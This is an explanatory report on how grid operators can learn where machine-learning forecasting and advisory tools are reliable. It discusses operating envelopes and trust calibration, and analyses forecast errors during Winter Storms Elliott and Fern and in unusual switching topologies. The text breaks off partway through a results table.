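# Teaching grid operators where machine-learning tools can and cannot be relied on

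## What do operators use machine learning for, and what is a tool's operating envelope?

Electricity grid operators run the high-voltage network from control rooms around the clock, keeping supply equal to demand and every line and transformer within its limits. They work largely from predictions, and a growing share of those predictions comes from machine-learning programs, which derive their rules from past records rather than following rules written by engineers, as older software does. These programs do well in conditions that resemble the records and can fail in conditions that do not. Teaching operators to tell these conditions apart involves both power engineering and psychology. Few researchers have studied it with grid operators themselves, so much of the evidence on how people learn a tool's limits comes from other professions and from laboratory volunteers.

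### The operator's day

A large thermal power station can need many hours to warm up, so someone has to decide a day ahead which plants will run. Engineers call this unit commitment, and it depends on hourly forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Demand minus wind and solar output is the net load, which all the other plants must cover. If the net load forecast is too low, the control room has too few plants warmed up for the evening peak, and if it is too high, customers pay for plants that idle.

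Several people share the job in a large control room. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) lists PJM's control-room staff as reliability engineers, master coordinators, meteorologists, generation dispatchers, master dispatchers and shift supervisors.

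On the day itself, operators monitor flows and voltages. Substations, power plants and weather stations send in a stream of measurements, called telemetry. A program called the state estimator combines the telemetry with a model of the network to estimate the grid's present condition. That condition depends on the topology, which is how the lines, transformers and busbars (the heavy conductors in a substation where circuits meet) are connected at that moment. The control room then uses the estimate to run what-if calculations, such as whether neighbouring lines would carry too much current if one line tripped. At TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, teams run these security studies continuously, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

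When a study shows that a line would overload, the operator can relieve the congestion by paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more. A far cheaper remedy is to change the topology by opening or closing switches. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded three TenneT operators working through the problem with a software tool. The operators picked the next day's data, found the congested hours in a table, looked up which lines were over their limits and by how much, compared the remedies on offer, and opened a substation drawing to see which switches would have to move. Operators give switching instructions by telephone.

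At the same time, operators have to balance generation and consumption. The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, must hold the frequency at 50 hertz, and when generation or consumption departs from the schedule, it makes up the difference with control energy, which is output it can call on at short notice. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, which Swissgrid published in February 2026, Steiner attributes these deviations to wrong weather or consumption forecasts, sudden changes at power plants and unusual international flows. Operators have the data to see an imbalance coming, Steiner writes, but on a busy day they often lack the time to analyse it. Alarms interrupt all of this work. Each one signals that a breaker has opened or a measurement has crossed a limit, and the operator must work out which alarms matter and whether they share a cause.

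### What is in use and what is on trial

Machine learning could help at nearly all of these points. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, drew on a survey conducted in late 2022 and early 2023 of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them at system operators. The CIGRE working group picked out five uses for their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment (whether the grid would stay stable through a sudden fault), alarm handling, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. These five uses are at very different stages.

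Grid operators' use of machine learning is most advanced in forecasting. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, runs two machine-learning forecasts, one of the charge held in the grid's batteries and one of the demand from very large customers with flexible consumption. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models. A separate neural network produces a forecast for some extreme weather, which suggests that ERCOT's engineers do not expect one set of models to work in all conditions.

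Swissgrid has gone a step further by letting its Optimizer act automatically. The Optimizer began as an advisory tool, which recommends an action or flags a risk and leaves the decision to the operator. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that predicts how much control energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators check the results afterwards.

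Tools that recommend switching are mostly still on trial. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, draws on interviews with nine grid operators and six vendors. It counts 13 grid operators with some form of switching optimiser live, but describes these as confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Typically, a support team runs the simulation and passes advice to the control-room operators. Only a handful of companies have begun to use machine learning to recommend switching, and the review lists fragility to network change among the drawbacks of machine learning.

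GridOptions, the tool in the TenneT study, is one of the few that operators use in the control room. It searches through possible switching actions for good combinations. Although Viebahn and colleagues call it AI-based, its method is optimisation, with no learned forecaster at its core. The difference matters when writing a lesson, because an optimiser goes wrong mainly when its inputs, network model or stated objective are wrong, whereas a learned model can go wrong even with correct inputs if its training data included no similar case.

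ERCOT lists machine learning only as a possibility for security studies. Its present calculation is slow enough to limit how many cases staff can study in real time, and a machine-learning approximation might allow more. Better conventional software can also help. TenneT's new grid-analysis platform made its standard security calculations at least ten times faster. Work on alarms is at an even earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, has presented an application called aLLarMa as a test of whether a language model can safely answer staff questions about alarms and operating data. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding the development of more tools to support operators in real time.

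Some trials end without a product, often for reasons other than the algorithm. At PJM, a volunteer team built a model that forecast power exchange with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. Another PJM project could show anomalies in local demand as a storm crossed the area, but the display didn't show what to do about them, and PJM dropped that project too. In October 2026, Wilden (2026) found in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities still used AI mainly to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back other uses.

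### How a model learns, and what an average hides

According to Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in Texas, developers build a model in four steps. They collect historical data, choose an algorithm, let the algorithm find patterns, and check its performance. The model then makes predictions from new data in real time.

Take a demand forecast. Each past hour supplies one case: the temperature, the time of day, the day of the week and so on, together with the demand that actually followed. The algorithm starts with arbitrary settings, predicts the demand for every case, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the settings to bring the average error down. With N past cases, it is looking for the settings that minimise

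(1/N) × Σ |predicted demand − actual demand|

or a close relative of this sum, such as one that squares each error so that large misses count for more. The range and mix of those N cases is the training distribution. An input unlike any of them is an out-of-distribution input.

Nothing in the formula represents physics or common sense. A rare kind of day enters the sum only as often as it occurred, so the algorithm gains little by getting it right, and it has few examples from which to learn how. The same thing happens again when developers test the model, since a good score over a whole year may consist almost entirely of ordinary days. Here are two invented forecasts, judged over a year with 355 ordinary days and 10 storm days:

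| | Error on ordinary days | Error on storm days | Average over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast A | 2.0% | 10% | 2.22% |
| Forecast B | 1.8% | 14% | 2.13% |

A buyer who compares the yearly averages will choose B. An operator on shift in a storm would much rather have A.

Reporting storm days separately helps, but having few storms limits what anyone can conclude. Suppose a warning tool gave the right answer in all ten storms on record. If the storms are independent, a tool that fails in 26% of storms would still do this about one time in twenty, so ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four at the usual 95% confidence level.

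### The operating envelope

A tool's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which tests have shown that it meets a stated standard. For example, tests might show that a wind forecast's error stays within 8% of installed capacity in nine hours out of ten when temperatures are above freezing and all weather feeds are working (the figures are invented). A developer can record the envelope in a model card, a short document that states a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits.

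In many conditions outside the envelope, nobody knows how well the tool performs, and it may perform well. A known failure condition, by contrast, is a recognisable situation in which the tool's errors are known to be larger or more frequent than usual. For the wind forecast, freezing drizzle could be one. Ice builds up on the blades and the turbines slow or stop, while the model, trained on few such nights, predicts high output because the wind is strong. The condition must be recognisable so that operators can tell when it applies. They can look for freezing drizzle in the weather report, but nothing on the screen picks out "days when the model is overconfident".

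Using a forecast outside its operating envelope is easily confused with a software fault or ordinary forecast error. If a software update shifts every forecast by an hour, that is a software fault: the program no longer does what its makers intended, and operators have to stop using it until someone repairs it. A 5% miss on a mild Tuesday is ordinary forecast error, which lies within the stated standard and which the control room covers by holding some plant in reserve. On the icy night the program runs as its makers built it, so no alarm sounds, but the error far exceeds what the reserve allows for. Since there is nothing to repair, the operator has to rely on the forecast less while the drizzle lasts and go back to it afterwards.

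ERCOT's list of possible future tools includes one that would do part of this work for the operator. It would learn which weather patterns tend to come with large errors in the net load forecast and warn the control room when one is on the way.

An envelope also goes out of date. Walter and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. Models trained on earlier years had learned habits that people had dropped. Walter and colleagues write that a model's performance can decline gradually, which makes it hard to say when to retrain it or switch to a backup. An envelope tested three years ago does not describe the current grid if the region has since filled up with data centres or rooftop solar panels.

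### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches the tool's reliability in a given situation. An operator with well-calibrated trust plans around the wind forecast on a mild night, but on a night of freezing drizzle calls the meteorologist and has another plant warmed up. Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, as when the operator accepts the icy night's forecast without question and runs short of power at six in the morning. Under-reliance means rejecting a tool when it is right, as when the same operator, after that shortage, keeps a spare gas plant running on every windy night of a mild spring, which customers pay for.

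Good calibration will not prevent every case of over-reliance. If a tool is right 95% of the time in some condition, and nothing distinguishes the other 5%, the best policy is probably to always follow it and accept occasional errors, because rejecting its advice at random would only add mistakes. Known failure conditions are of interest because teaching them may help operators split such a condition into one where the tool is nearly always right and another where it often isn't.

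Evidence from real control rooms is sparse and hard to interpret. When Swissgrid introduced the first version of its Optimizer, operators asked why a machine should do better at something they had done for decades, and they hardly used it. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. The operators may have been under-relying on the tool, but Steiner also says that it took a lot of time to use, and does not report how often the recommendations they ignored would have been right. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the operators relied on the tool too little or sensibly refused to use it because it was clumsy.

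The TenneT study has a similar gap. All eight senior operators who used GridOptions answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, and their scores averaged 69 out of 100, which Viebahn and colleagues label moderate. Whether 69 is too high or too low depends on how often the tool is wrong, and the test included no situation in which it gave poor advice. To prevent too much or too little trust, the designers proposed showing several options with the evidence for and against each, so that operators weigh alternatives instead of simply accepting or rejecting one answer. This is plausible, but the study did not test whether it works.

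Dislike of AI may not be the main obstacle. NESO reports that operators, contrary to assumptions, are not apprehensive about AI-based tools that help with their tasks, which fits the complaint at Swissgrid about time. But being willing to use a tool doesn't mean they will notice when it goes wrong. Although most operators would spot a frozen screen, many might miss a smooth, plausible forecast that is badly wrong on an icy night.

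An operator may not know that a tool is built on machine learning. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) describe some utilities building their own AI and others, especially smaller companies, buying products that already contain the models. A forecast screen can look the same after its supplier replaces the old equations with a neural network, and an operator who doesn't know about the change has no reason to ask what data the new model was trained on. Operators' existing training doesn't always cover this either. ERCOT notes that it has traditionally hired for experience with power systems, and that its on-the-job training does not necessarily cover machine learning.

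Operators in North America could learn about a tool's operating envelope through their mandatory training. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. Its standard PER-005 requires the organisations that run the grid to use a systematic approach to training their operators. These organisations must analyse the tasks of the job, base the training on that analysis, and then design, deliver and evaluate it. The training would cover a tool's operating envelope if the analysis treated judging a forecast as part of the task of using it.

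## Why do forecasts fail in extreme weather and on unusual days?

A forecast of load, the engineers' word for demand, can miss for two reasons. The weather forecast that went into it may have been wrong, or the model may have misjudged how much power people would use in the weather that actually came. Let x be the true weather, x̂ the forecast weather, f the model and y the actual load. Then

f(x̂) − y = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x) − y]

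A forecast's error is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Part of the error comes from bad weather input, and the rest is the model's own error, which would remain even with a perfect weather forecast. Engineers can separate the two afterwards by running the model again with the recorded weather. The error left in the second run is the model's own, and the difference between the two runs is the part caused by the weather input.

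In an invented example, the forecast temperature is 20°F and the model predicts a load of 100 gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). The actual temperature that morning is 15°F, and load reaches 106 GW. Given 15°F as its input, the model would have predicted 104 GW. The forecast is therefore 6 GW too low, with 4 GW due to the wrong temperature and 2 GW due to the model itself. The two errors can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a forecast can be accurate partly by luck.

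Dispatchers on shift need to distinguish between these two causes because the remedies differ. If the weather forecast is in doubt, a dispatcher can ask the meteorologist or compare several weather providers. If the day is unlike any in the model's training data, better weather data won't help much, and the dispatcher has to look for similar past days or hold more generation in reserve.

### Why the model's own error grows at extremes

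Few past cases resemble extreme weather. For example, PJM's load models in the winter of 2022 were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, brought an average effective temperature (air temperature adjusted for wind) of −7°F to PJM's area. Among the historic cold spells listed in PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the latest comparable day before Elliott is 31 January 2019, at −5°F, a few months before the training data began.

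A longer record would have included that day and 20 February 2015, which was as cold as Elliott. But it would also have added more years with older appliances and fewer solar roofs and data centres, all of which change how load responds to temperature. Developers have to choose between a long record with more extremes and a short one that resembles today's grid.

When the temperature falls below anything in its training data, a model has to extrapolate, and different kinds of model do this differently. In an invented example, the coldest day in the training data was 10°F, with a load of 130 GW, and load had been rising by 1 GW for each degree the temperature fell. A straight-line model continues the trend and predicts 140 GW at 0°F. A model built from decision trees, which averages the most similar past cases, predicts about 130 GW because its data includes no colder days. Actual load might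 be 150 GW if many heat pumps switch on their electric backup heaters in deep cold, or only 135 GW if most heaters were already running at full power at 10°F. The straight-line model could therefore be too low or too high, and operators couldn't determine which from its accuracy on ordinary winter days.

Holidays are scarce too. PJM's three years of training data contained only three Christmas Eves, which fell on a Tuesday, a Thursday and a Friday. In 2022, Christmas Eve was a Saturday. If a model has learned separate adjustments for cold, holidays and weekends, its forecast for a cold holiday on a weekend depends on how they combine, and the data contain no such day to check this against. Closed offices save power on a mild holiday, but in severe cold they still need heat to keep their pipes from freezing, and their workers are at home with the heating turned up.

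### Elliott: too little load

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. After a joint investigation, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) reported in *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) that most balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply to demand in each area, had forecast too little load for 23 and 24 December. One authority's day-ahead forecast for the 23rd was 11.6% too low, while many authorities aim to keep the error within 2–3%. Across the areas at the centre of the storm, forecasts for that day were too low by an average of 8.8% two days ahead and still 6.8% one day ahead.

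According to FERC and NERC, the forecasts failed mainly because actual temperatures differed from the weather forecasts and the models lacked recent data on similar cold over a holiday weekend.

In the days before the December 2022 storm in Texas, weather forecasts changed significantly from one run to the next and got the timing and intensity of the front wrong, according to ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023). Operators can see this kind of instability when it happens. If three successive weather forecasts for the same morning disagree, the load forecast built on the latest one deserves less confidence.

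PJM's account puts more weight on the model's own error than on bad weather input. Its day-ahead forecast for the peak on 23 December was 126,968 MW, about 9 GW (6.6%) below the actual peak of 136,010 MW. On the 24th the forecast was 9.4 GW too low. PJM says that the cold lay outside the training data and that the models had not been trained on such a steep drop in temperature together with a holiday and a weekend. It also considered whether a shift to electric heating had caused the miss, but found no sign of a large enough shift in its area. PJM doesn't say how much of the 9 GW came from each source of error, so its explanation is plausible but not measured.

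Machine learning was only part of the process that failed. PJM takes hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations from three vendors and averages them, giving more weight to the vendors that have done better. Several models then produce separate load forecasts, which PJM also combines by weighted average. Finally, support staff adjust the result for each model's known biases and settle the final forecast with the dispatchers.

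The staff's judgement improved the forecast for 23 December but probably worsened the one for the 24th. On the 22nd they raised the forecast peak for the next day from 124,600 MW to 127,000 MW, which was still far too low. For the 24th they began with a preliminary peak of 124,000 MW. While they worked on that forecast on the 23rd, load was running below expectations, and they concluded that the holiday was holding it down and would do so again the next day. The final forecast was 121,723 MW, and actual load was 131,113 MW.

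Their reasoning was understandable. In earlier years PJM had usually forecast too much load over the winter holidays, and the team had improved its procedures to correct for this. The correction suited ordinary holidays, but on 23 December the arctic front was still moving in, and load that had looked low in the morning kept climbing into the evening, in a pattern more like a summer day's.

Other grid operators gave similar explanations to S&P Global (2023). The forecast by MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, was 5.5% too low on 23 December, and a spokesperson said no December day in its historical data came close to the expected temperatures. The Southwest Power Pool, whose error was 9%, lacked data on extreme wind chill and thought its models might also have lowered the demand forecast to account for snow and ice that never came. New England's operator forecast its peak very accurately.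 Its spokesperson couldn't say exactly why, but pointed out that temperatures there may have been closer to normal and that fewer people there heat with electricity. That fits the training-data explanation, though one region's accurate forecast is weak evidence for it.

ERCOT's miss is harder to interpret. It forecast 67,775 MW for 22 December, and load reached 73,658 MW. An upgrade to its main forecasting system had gone live earlier that month, and ERCOT said the upgrade made the forecasts count the effect of holidays twice. The supplier, Itron, denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT hadn't had time to test the new features thoroughly. ERCOT fell back on another system, whose models could use only one provider's weather forecast. An operator who saw only the 8% error could not have told whether it came from double-counted holidays, which can be fixed, or from a lack of comparable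 cold days, which is a limit of the operating envelope.

PJM came close to cutting customers off mainly because of generator outages, not forecast error. It had planned for about 158 GW of operating capacity against a forecast peak of 127 GW, so a 9 GW forecast error alone would have fitted within the margin. But about 47 GW of generation was unavailable on the morning of the 24th, mostly because plants broke down, froze or couldn't get gas.

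### Fern: too much load

Three years later PJM made the opposite error. Winter Storm Fern arrived on 23 January 2026, and severe cold lasted for the rest of the month. PJM expected load on the morning of 27 January to break its winter record. In the end, load was almost the same as on the first day of Elliott:

| | Elliott, 23 December 2022 | Fern, 27 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day-ahead forecast of the peak | 127.0 GW | 147.2 GW |
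| Actual peak | 136.0 GW | 136.4 GW (preliminary) |
| Forecast minus actual | −9.0 GW | +10.8 GW |
| Why people were at home | Christmas weekend | Schools and offices closed by the storm |

In their *System Operations Report* (2026), Smith and Kimmel of PJM give an error of 7.65% for the peak hour that day, against an average of 1.87% for the peak hours of January. (The preliminary figures in the table would give 7.9%.)

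PJM attributes the miss to the weather and to closures. On 22 January the forecast effective temperature for the 27th was −2°F, but the actual figure was 6°F warmer, at 4°F. PJM's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this error affected the load forecast. PJM defends its forecast of 147 GW by comparing it with the record winter peak of 143.9 GW on 22 January 2025. It expected 27 January to be 2°F colder than that day, which it estimated would add about 2 GW, and it allowed about 2 GW more for load growth since then.

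That is about 1 GW per degree, so a 6°F temperature miss implies a load miss of about 6 GW. Subtracting 6 GW from the 147.3 GW that PJM was forecasting on 22 January leaves 141.3 GW, but the actual peak was 136.4 GW. In the formula, the first bracket is about +6 GW and the second about +5 GW. Warmer-than-forecast weather explains only a little over half of the load miss.

The estimate of 1 GW is uncertain. Between 21 and 22 January 2025 the effective temperature in PJM's area fell by 2°F and the peak rose by 4.6 GW, or 2.3 GW per degree. At that rate, 6°F would account for nearly 14 GW, more than the whole miss. Two consecutive days are a poor basis for a rate, since buildings keep losing heat through a long cold spell, but the two results are very far apart. The 6°F is also the error in the forecast from 22 January. PJM says the weather forecasts were still much too cold a day ahead, but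 gives no figure for the 27th. Its load forecast barely changed over those days, from 147.3 to 147.2 GW, so if the temperature forecast had improved, more of the day-ahead error would come from the model.

There is some independent evidence that temperature was not the only factor. On 29 January the effective temperature was 5°F, slightly milder than on the 27th, which should have lowered the peak. Instead, the peak was 2.6 GW higher, at 139.0 GW. People going back to work and school could have raised it, and so could the accumulated cold.

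Closures are hard to forecast because the information comes too late. PJM must publish its day-ahead load forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., only hours before the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m. No single place collects the announcements, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a list of closed schools into megawatts. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common, so past storms may be a poor guide to how many offices will shut. In the formula, the error from a closure counts as the model's own error if the model has no input for closures. If the model had such an input and someone set it to "open" the afternoon before, the error would come from a bad input, and x would have to stand for more than weather.

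Even a forecast corrected at 5 a.m. would have come too late for some decisions. Because of the way gas is sold over a weekend, PJM had until 9 a.m. on 23 January to commit gas plants for 24 to 27 January. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a review by PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift at $805 million over ten days. Uplift is what PJM pays plants when market prices don't cover their costs. Forecast error was only one reason for these payments. PJM also started plants early because it doubted that some could start in the cold or buy gas when needed.

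Texas had a milder version of the same error. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) says that load was high but lower than forecast, mainly because cloud kept parts of the state slightly warmer and because schools and businesses closed. A better forecast for PJM may have been possible. Enverus, which sells forecasts, claims an average day-ahead error of 1.83% for 26–30 January, compared with 3.89% for PJM's own forecast.

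### Why "add load in a cold snap" is the wrong lesson

An operator who worked through Winter Storm Elliott might well conclude that demand forecasts are too low in severe cold, and history seems to support this. In four of the five major cold-weather events that FERC and NERC count between 2011 and 2022, some forecasts fell short of the peak.

On 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's actual peak was 7.1% above the forecast. If a dispatcher had responded by adding 7.1% to the forecast in every later cold snap, the forecast for 27 January 2026 would have risen from 147.2 to 157.7 GW. That forecast was already 10.8 GW too high, so the error would have roughly doubled to 21.3 GW.

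The rule would have failed on other days that month too. Smith and Kimmel list four days in January 2026 on which PJM's peak-hour error exceeded 3%. On 12 January the forecast was 3.56% too low because the weather was colder than expected. On the 20th, the day after a public holiday, it was 4.59% too high even though temperatures were colder. On the 27th and 28th it was too high because the weather was warmer than expected. Cold weather alone therefore doesn't predict the direction of the error.

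A useful lesson would tie the direction of the forecast error to something the operator can check. If schools across the region announce closures after the forecast is issued, morning load will probably be lower than forecast. Load will probably also be lower if the latest temperature readings are warmer than the weather forecast, and higher if they are colder. If the expected temperature is below anything in the training data, the error may be large and could be in either direction. These conditions can occur together and push the error in opposite directions, as they did when the front reached PJM on a holiday.

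Operators also have to keep the forecast separate from the reserve margin. Because a shortage does more harm than a surplus, it can be sensible to have extra generation ready in a storm even when the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. But a dispatcher who builds that caution into the forecast without saying so makes it harder for others to see how much reserve there is.

Such days are hard to see in PJM's monthly averages because its forecasts are usually close. According to FERC and NERC, its peak forecast missed by more than 3% on only one of the first 23 days of December 2022.

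### Wind and solar

The same formula applies to wind and solar power, with output in place of load. For a wind turbine, f is mostly a power curve. Output rises steeply with wind speed until the generator reaches its maximum, then stays level. At around 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), a typical turbine shuts down to prevent damage, which engineers call high-wind cut-out.

Near the cut-out speed, at which turbines shut down to protect themselves, a small error in the wind forecast can cause a large error in the power forecast. Suppose a 500 MW wind farm is forecast to produce its full output in a wind of 24 metres per second. If the wind reaches 26, the output may fall to zero, although the wind forecast was off by only 8%. Averaging several forecasts doesn't solve this. If half of them put the wind above the cut-out speed, the average is 250 MW, which a single farm in steady wind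 will hardly ever produce. Over a large region, turbines cut out at different times, so the total output falls more gradually. Turbines also tend to restart only once the wind has dropped well below the cut-out speed, so output can stay low for a while after it was forecast to recover.

Ice on the blades can stop wind turbines even when the wind forecast is perfect. The ice can remain after freezing drizzle has ended, so an operator who trusts the forecast again as soon as the weather report no longer shows drizzle may be doing so too early.

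A winter storm does not always mean little wind power, however. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) lists high-wind shutoffs among the causes of plant outages, yet wind farms in PJM's area produced more on average during Elliott than the 13% of installed capacity that PJM counted on. That is a low threshold, and exceeding it does not show whether the hourly wind forecasts were accurate. But it is a reason not to teach operators to expect little wind power in every storm.

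Solar forecasts often go wrong after a snowstorm, when the sky clears but the panels are still covered. A model without snow depth as an input predicts a sunny day's output. Fern left 10 to 20 inches of snow in parts of PJM's area, with a crust of sleet in some places, and little of it melted in the cold that followed. According to Romero Luna's figures, solar output over the ten days from 24 January was about 25% below the 2025 average. Much of that gap must come from short winter days, so it isn't a measure of the snow's effect.

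A solar forecast that was too high while snow covered the panels can become too low when the snow slides off. Output may jump within an hour or so, and a forecast that relies heavily on the previous day's output will miss the increase. The cold also makes panels more efficient, and the surrounding snow reflects extra light onto them. Steep panels usually clear before flat ones, so output recovers unevenly across a region. Snow on rooftop panels shows up as a change in load, because households draw more power from the grid while their panels are covered.

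Wildfire smoke blocks and scatters sunlight, so a forecast that only accounts for clouds will put solar output too high, even under a cloudless sky. Thick smoke also cools the ground, which can reduce the use of air conditioning. This lower demand partly offsets the lost solar output in the net load, so an operator who corrects only the solar forecast for smoke may hold more reserve than the day needs.

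### Machine-learned weather forecasts

The weather input itself increasingly comes from machine learning. Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The newer models learn from decades of past weather and now do better than conventional ones on many standard measures.

Machine-learning forecasts can be more accurate than physical models for some kinds of extreme weather. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the main ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physical model many times from slightly different starting points. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It was also better at predicting extreme weather, the tracks of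 tropical cyclones and wind power production.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading machine-learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physical model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The machine-learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

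The two results are compatible. A very hot day can be rare and still have close parallels in forty years of data from around the world, whereas a record by definition exceeds anything previously measured at that place. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones out of one version's training data. They then tested the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

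All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. The usual overall score did not reveal this failure. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Training load models on cold spells from other regions might similarly improve their forecasts, although heating and buildings vary more between regions than cyclone physics does.

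The findings on records suggest that a machine-learned weather model tends to be too warm in record cold and too cool in record heat. Both errors make the load forecast too low. But this applies only to weather that breaks records. In Fern, the weather forecasts for PJM were too cold, and an operator who had corrected them for an expected warm bias would have made the error worse.

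## Why do advisory tools fail when the grid is switched into an unusual configuration?

Opening or closing a switch on the high-voltage grid redistributes power over the connected lines. A tool trained before the switching may keep predicting the old flows.

In a simple example, three equal lines connect three buses (points where lines, generators and loads meet) in a triangle. A power plant at bus 1 sends 90 MW to a city at bus 3. The power can flow directly or through bus 2, and it divides between the two routes in inverse proportion to their impedance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes the current. The route through bus 2 consists of two lines, so it has twice the impedance and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW, and the route through bus 2 carries 30 MW.

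Now a crew takes the direct line out for repair, and all 90 MW flows through bus 2. A model trained on years of data with all three lines in service has learned that one third of the power flows through bus 2, so it still predicts 30 MW there. If each line can carry 70 MW, the tool shows a line at less than half its limit when it is overloaded by 20 MW. This can happen even when the load and weather are ordinary and every measurement is correct.

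A few past cases with the line open don't help if the model has no input for topology. Suppose the line was open in 1% of past hours. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 90 = 30.6 MW, which is still hopeless when the line is open. So let s be 1 when the direct line is closed and 0 when it is open. The flow through bus 2, in megawatts, is

90 × (1 − ⅔s)

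A model can learn this rule only from data that include both values of s. Developers therefore have to include the topology as an input and train the model on enough different topologies.

### Too many configurations to train on

Developers can simulate the flows for any arrangement of switches, which gives them an advantage over load forecasters, who can't create a record cold spell to collect data on it. But the number of arrangements makes this difficult. A grid with 200 lines has 200 possible single outages, 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples.

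*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventional program takes about 0.012 seconds per case on a 118-bus grid with two outages. At that speed, one processor would take more than four hours to calculate all the triples for a single pattern of load and generation, and more than four years to do so for every hour of a year. A company could spread the work over many processors, but line outages account for only some of the possible configurations. Many substations also have two busbars, and operators can choose which one each line, generator or load connects to. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper limit of 2^532 topologies, a 161-digit number, for a test grid with 186 lines.

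Almost none of these possible configurations will ever occur, but the topology changes every day. *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites averages of more than 10 switching-related changes a day in China, and 5 to 20 switching actions a day in France. Many of these changes are probably routine, so a few years of records would contain similar ones. The rare combinations come mostly from maintenance, storms and recovery from blackouts.

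Grid companies schedule much of their line work for mild months, when demand is low, and several lines may be out at once for weeks. Engineers call a grid with one component missing N-1 and a grid with two missing N-2. While one line is out for maintenance, every what-if case with one more component removed is N-2. A tool tested only on single outages is then outside its operating envelope for the whole study, even on a calm day.

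Storms knock out neighbouring lines together, but randomly chosen training cases seldom include such outages. If a grid has 200 lines and four of them run through the same valley, only 6 of the 19,900 possible pairs have both lines in the valley. A developer who drew 10,000 pairs at random would get about three of these.

After a blackout, operators restart power plants in isolated pockets, energise lines one at a time and gradually join the pockets together. Within hours the grid passes through many configurations that may not appear in its records. Demand is unusual too, because refrigerators and heaters all start at once when the power returns.

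### Learned substitutes for power-flow calculation

A power-flow calculation uses the loads and generator outputs to compute the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. The standard method, Newton-Raphson, begins with a guess and corrects it until the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. A what-if study may need thousands of these calculations every five minutes, so researchers are trying to replace the calculations with neural networks that produce an answer in one pass.

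The simplest neural networks take a list of loads and generator outputs and treat the topology as fixed. Graph neural networks also receive a map of which buses are connected. At each step, the network combines the data for each bus with the data for its neighbours, using the same learned rule for every bus. If a line opens, its two ends stop exchanging data. Because the rule isn't specific to any bus, it can carry over to a topology that was absent from training.

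How well it carries over depends on the training. Rivera and colleagues tested three graph models on the 118-bus grid and measured the mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus. One unit is customarily 100 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 100 MW. These are the average mismatches for the most accurate model, CANOS-PF:

| Topologies in training | Tested on intact grid | One component out | Two components out |
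| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
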